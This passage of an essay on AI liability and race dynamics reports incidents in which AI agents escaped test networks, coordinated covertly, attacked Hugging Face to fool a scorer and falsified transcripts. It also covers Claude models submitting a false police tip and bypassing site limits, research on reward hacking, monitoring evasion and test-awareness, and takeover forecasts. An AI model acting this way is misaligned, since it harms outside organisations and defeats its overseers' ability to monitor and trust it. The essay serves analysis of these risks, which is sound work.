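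A repair protects only those who install it, so some users remain at risk even when defenders find a flaw first. Suppose defenders use an AI model to find a serious flaw in software that runs a million websites. The software's makers issue a repair, and 90% of the sites install it within a week. The other 100,000 are still exposed, and by then attackers with similar models have learned from the announcement that there is a flaw to look for. A website owner who delays the repair also puts visitors at risk, much as the owners of the hijacked cameras put strangers at risk.

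In biology, the benefit of a filter depends on how much a model would help someone who wanted to do harm. The best experiment so far found that AI models gave beginners little help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed a core set of tasks, compared with five (about 7%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis of the pooled results estimated that it was 1.4 times as likely as the internet group to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

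Those models were also more than a year old by the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gave the new model to teams of experts, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 days without it, compared with 8.4 days in the equivalent estimate for an earlier model. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which technical details mattered. The two studies measure different people doing different work, so they do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that a biology filter now slows a trained scientist more than a beginner. Among honest customers, trained scientists also lose the most from such a filter.

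## Running the checks on AI accidents, hidden defects and loss of control

Misuse filters are designed to catch customers who want to do harm. They do little to prevent accidents, where an AI system causes harm that nobody intended, as when a chatbot deepens a teenager's despair or a program being tested breaks into another company's computers. The results of the four checks for such accidents depend on who gets hurt and whether the developer can see the fault.

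| Kind of harm | Who is hurt | Who can see it | How long until it shows | Can the developer pay? | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | The user and the user's family | The company, which keeps the chats; parents seldom | Months to a few years | A large company can, a start-up may not | Cigarettes |
| Accidents that hurt outsiders | Businesses, public agencies and strangers | Mainly the developer, if it searches its records | Days to months | Yes, so far, because the damage has been small | Hijacked cameras |
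| Defects hidden from the maker | Users and outsiders | Perhaps nobody | Unknown | Depends on the damage | "Light" cigarettes |
| Loss of control | Everyone | Experts disagree about whether it is coming | Possibly only when it is too late | No | The ozone layer |

### A chatbot company that ran out of money

Character.AI runs an app where people create and talk to chatbots that play celebrities or fictional characters. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021, and within two years investors valued it at $1 billion. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the lawsuit alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot, and that the company did not tell a parent or offer help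 when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

More families sued. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused those deaths and injuries. States also sued. Pennsylvania's suit concerned a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

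Most of this harm falls on the user's own household, so b is close to 1. The problem is q, because parents seldom see the conversations and a lonely fourteen-year-old can't easily judge whether a chatbot is doing any good. The precaution also makes the product less appealing to the user, since a chatbot that tells a devoted user to go to bed or see a counsellor is less fun than one that keeps talking.

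The claims arrived far sooner than they did for asbestos. Garcia sued about three years after the company started, while it still had money and customers, and it has since introduced new limits for minors. But on October 12, 2026, it filed for bankruptcy, listing assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each. Its chief executive blamed legal and regulatory troubles, among other causes. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports, citing court papers, that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly on computing and staff. Losing about $100 million a year, it would have needed new money even if nobody had sued. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that buyers or courts will drive an unsafe AI company out of business.

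Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the technology. In early December Character.AI announced that a bidder had won the platform itself for more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. If the debts are near the top of the range, the two deals would cover about half of them, before deducting the costs of the bankruptcy.

Most of the people who built the product had left by then. Google licensed the technology and rehired the founders in 2024, in a deal that press reports at the time put at about $2.7 billion, much of it to buy out shareholders. Garcia sued two months later. Another founder might conclude that it is best to grow quickly and sell before the claims arrive. More encouragingly, Google had to join the settlement, so the next large company that wants a start-up's engineers has a reason to look into the harm their product may have done.

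A buyer in this kind of bankruptcy sale usually takes the business free of most old claims. If Character.AI were sold this way, the app would keep running, and its new owner would have a reason to prevent further injuries but would owe little for past ones.

The chat records were also for sale. The original plan covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. Forty-two attorneys general objected that the first bidder's contract did not require it to keep Character.AI's privacy promises. Selling the records at a higher price would leave more money for creditors, including anyone with an unpaid injury claim, but would weaken other users' privacy. Character.AI has since said the accounts and data of users under 18 will not go to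 the buyer.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into it from inside OpenAI's research network, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

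OpenAI had been getting warnings for two months. In its technical report, the company traces the trouble to May 8, when an agent in training could not finish a spreadsheet task without the internet and tried to break out to reach it. Four days later, another agent left a note on a shared server asking other agents to upload a missing file if they had it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26, some had used it to help them reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed part of this.

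On June 27 a security alarm went off. The staff on call traced it to a test whose agents were using the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. The managers responsible for security incidents had not understood the significance of the message board.

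The agents were in contact again the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

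Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the makers of the test had unintentionally included flaws that nobody could exploit. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. However, they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, so they attacked Hugging Face and searched it for clues about how to fool the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

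Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran commands inside Hugging Face's working systems, obtained internal credentials and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 17 OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On July 19 an alarm at OpenAI revealed other strange activity, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because it knew an intruder had taken them. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21.

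OpenAI thus learned of its own role a week after the break-in ended, and only after Hugging Face had spoken up. OpenAI's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, and a small hospital might not have noticed the break-in at all.

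The closest older case is the hijacked cameras of 2016, whose owners did not know that their cameras were being used to attack strangers. OpenAI was better placed to notice, since it had the records and the experts to read them. It also says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, the company had good protection where customers would notice a failure, and much weaker protection in internal tests, where an accident would mainly hurt outsiders. The private-return formula predicts this difference, but there was also a technical reason for it, because a filter that blocks dangerous actions would spoil a test of a model's full ability. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which can raise an alarm without blocking anything.

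Wijk and colleagues also describe how much their work depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, and they stated that the report discloses any removals that were important to their conclusions. They were in a stronger position than the Saranac Laboratories had been under contract to the asbestos companies. But they acknowledged that such a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions.

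The records were not fully reliable because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated. The investigators also had far too much text to read in six days on site, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they saw no sign that the model lied to them but were not confident that they would have caught a lie.

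### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. It found that three of its models had reached real organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. Two of the organisations had not noticed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and in August found another case, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the company's explanation that Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access", but someone had set up the test wrongly and the connection was real.

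In October Anthropic published a review of less serious incidents on ordinary websites, including those of federal, state and local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. One model submitted a real government form when it should have used a practice copy. Another ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation, and a third obtained public records without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. The company considers the real-world impact minimal but has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

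The best-known case is a false tip about a murder. On July 18 Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved killings. Claude filled in the page's tip form as if it were someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description, although the page described no suspect. The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it.

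Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police on October 7. The police had known nothing about it until then, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police department as calling the two-month delay "unacceptable".

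Liability gives a developer little reason to prevent this sort of accident. If a false tip gets through and wastes $1,000 of detectives' time, hardly any city would sue, even if it knew which company was responsible. If a developer's models cause 10,000 such incidents a year, each in a different place, the annual harm is $10 million, but λ is still close to zero.

### Faults that the developer cannot see

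OpenAI and Anthropic could at least find these accidents by searching their records. A harder case is an illegible harm, which people cannot see or do not understand when they decide whether to buy, sell or permit a product. In November 2025 Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, applied a similar idea to AI safety research. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI system until it is solved. If a problem is illegible, they may release the system because they do not realize they should wait.

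Dai concluded that solving legible problems can increase the danger by removing a developer's reason to delay release. Suppose a developer will release a powerful model as soon as it has fixed the last problem its leaders can see, which will take four years, or two if more researchers help. The model also has a fault the leaders can't see, which has a 20% chance of causing a disaster unless it is fixed. The few people working on that fault have a 25% chance of fixing it within two years and a 50% chance within four. The risk of disaster is then 10% if the model is released after four years and 15% if it is released after two, so the extra researchers increase the risk by half by bringing the release forward.

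The result changes if competition forces the developer to release the model after two years, whether or not the visible problem is solved. Solving it then makes the model safer without bringing the release forward. So Dai's conclusion depends on whether a known, unsolved problem delays a release. OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 is mixed evidence on this. It restarted its security tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, but after the Hugging Face attack it stopped all training and use of the research model responsible.

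One reader distrusted any argument that useful work is harmful because other people will respond to it badly. Dai replied that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same structure, since a capable model also does harm only if somebody releases it too early. Dai also expected Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, to object that researchers may have to solve today's visible problems to gain the skills for the obscure ones. Dai responded by asking whether there are still more obscure problems that deserve the effort first. Other readers thought safety researchers already knew the basic idea.

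Dai's practical advice is easier to accept than the claim about legible problems. Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Selikoff made the harm from asbestos legible, and his figures gave unions and legislators a reason to act.

The method that Christiano helped develop also shows how an illegible problem can arise. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model give more answers like the highly rated ones. If an answer is wrong but looks right to the raters, training still rewards it. The reader who distrusted Dai's argument still agreed that work on visible problems can make hidden ones worse, and gave this method as the main example.

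Models can learn to satisfy other kinds of grader too, such as the automatic tests that check whether a program works. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward in a way its trainers did not intend. In a November 2025 paper, Anthropic's researchers studied an experimental model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools. When the researchers then trained it on human ratings in the usual way, it behaved well in conversation, where most customers would have judged it, but still misbehaved when it worked alone on longer tasks.

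Anthropic later found that its own training had the same weakness. In April 2026 it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and inspected them. More than 10% had faults, including ways to cheat, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations this model tried to escape from its test environment, attack outside systems and evade monitoring, while the same model before that training did nothing comparable. Anthropic does not consider reward hacking the only cause of such behaviour.

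Tests would catch these faults if models behaved the same way in a test as in real use. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In a comparable case, the EPA revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly during it, though on the road they produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that program on purpose, but a model could develop similar behaviour in training without anyone at the AI company intending it or knowing about it.

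Anthropic found that in the accidental break-ins, Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and took harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of its task. A model that is reckless because it treats everything as an exercise may be less dangerous in ordinary use than in tests, or it may be reckless in both. A good test score, like a low tar number, is therefore of little use to a buyer until someone has compared the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour outside them, as researchers eventually did for Volkswagen's cars by measuring their emissions on the road.

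### Loss of control

The most serious worry is that highly capable AI systems will acquire power that people cannot take back. In November 2026 Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

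Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophes of this kind by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They think no organisation will give a system control of important tasks until it has worked well on minor ones, so a model that badly misread its instructions would fail long before it had much power. They also expect people to stay in charge through ordinary engineering, such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs, even if nobody learns how to give an AI system the right goals.

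The Hugging Face attack counts against the first of these arguments, because the agents took access to another company's systems that nobody had given them. It fits the second argument better. OpenAI had given many agents the same password to a shared server and had let a test continue after investigating an alarm. These are familiar security failures with familiar remedies, and OpenAI stopped the agents within a day of understanding what they had done. The disagreement is largely about whether such remedies will keep working as the models improve. Neither a break-in by agents trying to fool a scorer nor Christiano's forecast can settle that. His forecast is an informed judgement, but there is no record of past takeovers to support it.

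The market does little to prevent loss of control, whatever its probability. The harm would fall on everyone, so a single customer's share of it, b, is about one eight-billionth, even smaller than for a spray can in 1974. No company could pay the damages, and there might be no court to award them.

### What is different about AI

A short delay between an injury and a claim strengthens liability, and most of the known AI accidents came to light within months. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip after 81 days. At 5% interest, a dollar of damages due after 81 days is worth 99 cents today, compared with 23 cents for a dollar due after 30 years. The witnesses and the company are also still around after such a short delay.

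This advantage depends on somebody looking for problems. Asbestos eventually made people ill whether or not anyone studied them, but the false tip would have stayed in a spam folder if Anthropic had not searched its own transcripts. Eighty-one days is also a long time when a developer may replace a model within months, so outsiders may learn what a model did only after they have started using its successor.

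The older remedies also relied on survivors. People who fell ill from asbestos in the 1960s and 1970s brought the lawsuits that protected later workers, but an uncontrollable AI system might leave nobody in a position to do the same. The lessons would have to come from smaller accidents first. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers, who currently need an invitation, to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and examine the training data.

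Developers are more open about these problems than the tobacco and asbestos companies were. OpenAI, for example, published 37 pages on its own failure. A detailed incident report, unlike a general warning of catastrophe, can help buyers tell one developer from another, and it also helps other developers see what to fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that now stops a test and alerts a person if a model tries to break out. But as Forlini notes, OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Such disclosure is also voluntary, and companies may disclose less if they see honest reports lead to lawsuits.

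The heads of AI companies would themselves suffer in a catastrophe, which was hardly true of the executives who sold asbestos, but this only partly corrects their incentives. Suppose a precaution would reduce the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the precaution is worth $80 trillion to the world. A developer worth $1 trillion, with 5,000 employees, would gain $1 billion for its shareholders and $50 million for its staff, or about one part in 76,000 of the world's benefit. It would pay $500 million for the precaution out of self-interest, but would not accept a delay that cost it $20 billion for the same reduction in risk.

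People also care about their families and about strangers, so this sum understates the real motive. But competition weakens that motive, because a company that stops alone removes only its own part of the danger and may lose its market. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training and releases, but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic has called for governments and developers to set up a legally binding, verifiable way to pace the whole industry.

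## Estimating how far AI companies' incentives fall short

A developer that slows down alone bears all the losses from the delay but gets only a small part of the benefit. Rough estimates of both show how large a correction the law would have to make and which assumptions matter most.

### A disaster larger than the company

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) turns a remark by Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, into a calculation. Ball imagined that Anthropic released a model and an attacker used it to do $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth $800 billion, so a lawsuit for the full amount, about six times its value, would bankrupt it. Ball concluded that companies have little incentive to avoid such disasters if doing so costs them money today.

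Baker added a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a limit on what the company can lose. Much of a company's value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis, so Baker assumed that a $400 billion claim would be enough to destroy the company and that a larger claim would make no difference.

Society's gain from prevention = $5 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $500 million

The company's gain from prevention = $400 billion ÷ 10,000 = $40 million

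The company therefore has 8% of the incentive society would want it to have. Changing the probability changes both amounts by the same proportion, so the 8% depends only on the size of the company and the size of the disaster.

The limit of $400 billion is probably too low. If a claim of that size destroys the company, its shareholders lose the whole $800 billion, and prevention is worth $80 million to them. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion by the end of November 2026, which would raise the value of prevention to shareholders to $130 million, about a quarter of its value to society. But Ball's example assumes that a court would make the developer pay for an attacker's crime, and American courts refused to hold fertiliser makers liable in that way. If the company expects only a one-in-four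 chance of such a ruling, the original $40 million value of prevention falls to $10 million.

These sums are the most that each side would pay to remove the whole risk. The first precautions usually reduce risk more than later ones. Baker's figures for this case fit a rule in which every $20 million of spending cuts the remaining risk to a tenth. The company keeps spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. The same rule gives the following results for other cases.

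| Case | Company spends | Efficient spending | Expected harm that remains after the company's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's example | $13 million | $35 million | $109 million |
| Disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance | $33 million | $55 million | $109 million |
| Disaster has a 1-in-100,000 chance | Nothing | $15 million | $50 million |
| Company can lose $1.3 trillion | $24 million | $35 million | $33 million |
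| Company can lose only $100 billion | $1 million | $35 million | $434 million |
| Each tenfold cut in risk costs $100 million | Nothing | $106 million | $500 million |

In Baker's example, the company has only 8% of the incentive but spends more than a third of the efficient amount, because the first dollars spent on safety reduce expected harm so much. Expected harm is still $109 million, compared with $8.7 million at the efficient level of spending. A weak incentive can also lead a company to spend nothing, when safety is so expensive or the danger seems so remote that even the first dollar spent saves the company less than a dollar.

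Baker also considers the possibility that legally required spending achieves only half as much per dollar as voluntary spending. Even then, adding about $32 million of required spending to the company's $13 million would reduce the remaining expected harm from $109 million to $17 million.

The calculation is less clear when the precaution is a delay, because customers then lose the use of the product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a developer without competitors would release at the right time only if the harm to others, divided by the harm the developer pays for, equaled the benefit to customers divided by the developer's profit. On Baker's figures, others bear $4.6 trillion and the company $400 billion, a ratio of 11.5. If customers gained more than $11.50 for each dollar of profit, the company would release its model too late, even though it pays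 for so little of the harm.

According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei rejects the idea that liability alone can ensure safety and wants regulation as well. An article in Lawfare adds that competition to be first makes the judgment-proof problem worse.

### Would developers protect themselves?

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers too. Some people conclude that a rational, well-informed developer has no reason to race, and that the real danger is ignorance of what a new system will do.

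For the 5,000 staff in the earlier example, avoiding a 1-in-10,000 chance of death is worth $5 million in total, compared with $8 trillion for everyone on Earth. Concern for their own lives therefore gives the staff only one part in 1.6 million of the incentive that would be best for society.

Self-preservation could still stop a developer if it outweighed the gains from going ahead. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that it often would not, because the benefits to a developer can far outweigh the personal risk. An engineer who values their life at $10 million would give up $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, which is too little to make many people leave a well-paid job. The same calculation fails for large risks, because it implies that people would accept a 10% chance of death for $1 million, and most would refuse. Self-preservation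 is therefore most likely to stop developers when they believe the danger is large.

But a developer that fears advanced AI may also fear its rivals. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley considers a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. If the company dropped out, its leaders would double their own risk of a bad outcome, from 20% to 40%. If every company trusts itself more than the others, they may all race out of self-preservation.

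Other motives are harder to value in money. Reputation gives a company a strong reason to prevent accidents it would survive, but little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy it, because shareholders would already lose their whole investment. Founders and employees may also care about strangers far more than assumed in these calculations, and accept lower profits as a result.

A company's beliefs about the risk could matter more than any of these factors. In the table, a company that faces a 1-in-10,000 risk but believes it is 1 in 100,000 spends nothing. The blog post *foom liability* guesses that liability would provide a tenth of the ideal incentive, close to Baker's 8%, but treats overconfident laboratories that see no danger of extinction as the bigger worry. Such laboratories might still respond to penalties for a medium-sized accident. Competition makes overconfidence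 more dangerous. If any one of ten companies can launch the same risky project, the least worried company determines whether it goes ahead.

### How a race reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put the argument about racing into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). A two-team version shows how it works.

1. One team starts with a lead, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Each team chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe. Care costs speed, so the team with the highest ability minus care finishes first.
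3. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner scores 1 and the loser scores 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds the other winning. In a disaster, both score 0.
4. The leader chooses the most care it can take without tempting the other team to overtake.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5. If the leader took full care, the follower could win with a care level just below 0.7, for an expected payoff of almost 0.7, compared with 0.5 for losing. The leader therefore cuts its own care to 0.6. The follower would now have to go below 0.3 to win, which would give it less than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it can expect from losing, so it stays behind. This leaves a 40% chance of disaster, even though both teams would prefer a safe AI.

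In general, the leader's level of care is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 would remove the danger. Extra teams tend to shrink the lead. If abilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the best team is ahead by an average of one third with two teams, but only one sixth with five. The full model also suggests that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities, so openness alone may not calm a race.

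Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identified five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate instead: trust in the other side, a large gain from cooperating, a small loss if the other side does not reciprocate, a small advantage from cheating, and a bad outcome if everyone races. A payoff table shows how these interact. The numbers are what one company gets.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
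|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 8 | 2 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, which is the same prisoner's dilemma that buyers of leaded petrol faced. If the payoff for rushing past a careful rival were only 5 instead of 8, each company would prefer to be careful as long as it was more than two-thirds sure that the other would be too. If a careful company that fell behind also still got 1, it would need to be only half sure, because companies need less trust in each other when they lose less by falling behind.

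*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the original table describes the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize and overlook that racing provokes others to race. On that view, the 8 in the table is too high.

### The Chicago model

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of companies developing AGI affects the risk of catastrophe. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows the company down. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe increases.

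One reason may be that doubling its speed raises a company's chance of winning by a larger proportion when it has more rivals. If one of two equally fast companies doubles its speed, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%, an increase of a third. If one of ten equally fast companies does so, its chance rises from 10% to 18%, an increase of about four-fifths.

The model also has a critical number of companies, above which each company expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway. When there are fewer companies, a company expects to benefit from achieving AGI. For example, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which everyone loses 100, and otherwise the winner gains 40.

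| Company's situation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI | 0 |
| The company builds it alone | –2 |
| The company stays out and a rival builds it | –30 |
| The company races and has an even chance of winning | –16 |

The company would rather nobody built AGI, but if a rival will build it anyway, it is better off racing. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the danger and call for regulation while investing billions of dollars (UChicago Harris, 2026). A common rule could leave all of them better off, so they could support one out of self-interest.

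In this example, making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change the company's decision, because the extra loss falls on it whether or not it races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also concludes that players race however large the catastrophe is. But this result depends on catastrophe being just as likely when the rival develops alone. If leaving the race gave the rival time to be careful and cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 15%, the company's expected loss from staying out would be 15, slightly less than from racing. Self-preservation can therefore keep a developer out of the race if it believes that staying out will make catastrophe less likely.

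In the Chicago model, cutting companies' resources can increase the risk of catastrophe. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it also lowers the risk, because they spend some of the extra money on safety. Above the critical number of companies, it raises the risk. A company that can convincingly commit to moving slowly may lead its rivals to slow down too, and a cautious public project could have a similar effect.

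The finding about the number of companies assumes that they share a fixed pool of resources, but a new company may bring in money and chips that would otherwise have gone to another industry. Consolidation also brings the usual harms of monopoly, such as high prices.

Companies' incentives to pause also depend on timing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. They risk a disaster whenever the more capable AI is ahead of that knowledge. In one outcome, companies that are level with each other pause if they are slightly too far ahead of safety knowledge, but race if they are much too far ahead. A short pause is enough to close a small gap, but closing a large one requires them to give up more, and the danger grows more slowly as the gap widens. An agreement to pause may therefore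 be easier to keep if it starts early. Faster safety research does not guarantee a pause, because racing can remain stable even when safety knowledge advances almost as quickly as AI can.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for a developer to go too fast: it discounts the future, it ignores harm to others, and it wants to beat its rivals. Removing the rivals would eliminate only the third. A monopoly that could do $5 trillion of damage could still lose no more than its own value.

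### How much caution would be best?

Calling a race too fast implies that a slower speed would be better. Economists have proposed several ways to find that speed, and their answers depend on different factors.

Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) examines whether a society should continue with AI that might bring both rapid growth and extinction. As Choi and colleagues note, the answer depends crucially on how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 points, and AI would multiply incomes by twenty. If every doubling of income adds the same number of points, a year of life might then be worth 9 points, and a person would accept up to a one-in-three chance of death in exchange. But if no amount of money can add more than 1 point, the person should accept at most about a 14% chance. People who already live comfortably have less reason to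 take the risk, unless AI would also save their lives by curing diseases.

Jones's later *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year on AI risk can be justified even if we give no weight to future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year, or $3 trillion over a decade. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, the $3 trillion would be worth spending as long as it reduced everyone's chance of death by about 0.09 percentage points. The most uncertain part of the estimate is whether spending can achieve this, because nobody knows how much another billion dollars of safety research would reduce the danger.

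Acemoglu and Lensman argue in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that if people can learn about a technology's dangers over time, they should adopt it slowly at first and then faster. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one would have a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to 8%, and after twenty years to 3%, so wider use becomes easier to justify. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the damage it might do grows along with its productivity. Their argument is strongest when small-scale use reveals the dangers of large-scale use. It is weaker for an AI model that behaves well until it has real power, because people would wrongly conclude from early use that the model is safe.

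In the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), the developer has a self-preservation motive because it suffers from its product's wider effects just as any household does. But it still ignores most of the harm to others, and it expects less harm than society does. Suppose each copy of a program is worth $150 to its user. Society expects a copy to do $200 of harm to other people, but the developer expects only $100. If the government makes the developer pay for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay $100 per copy and releases a program that society would have held back. A tax set in advance at $200 per copy would prevent the release, but taxes of this kind can encourage too much early testing.

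Guerreiro and colleagues instead recommend approval in two stages. A regulator first either allows the release or orders a trial of a certain size, then uses the results to decide whether the product can stay. The chance that a trial produces useful information is

π = (m / k)^α

where m is the number of people in the trial, k is the number that would guarantee an answer, and α determines how quickly larger trials help. If k is one million and α is one half, a trial with 10,000 people has a 10% chance of being informative, and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance. The case for this approach rests on the regulator's ability to withdraw a bad product. That works for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

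### Who pays for safety research?

Safety research is partly a public good, because a published discovery helps developers that paid nothing for it. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would reduce the expected losses of each of five developers by $40 million. Together they would save $200 million, but none would fund the project alone. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $20 million to save $40 million. The tobacco companies overcame this problem in 1954 by jointly funding a research committee, though its purpose was to protect cigarette sales.

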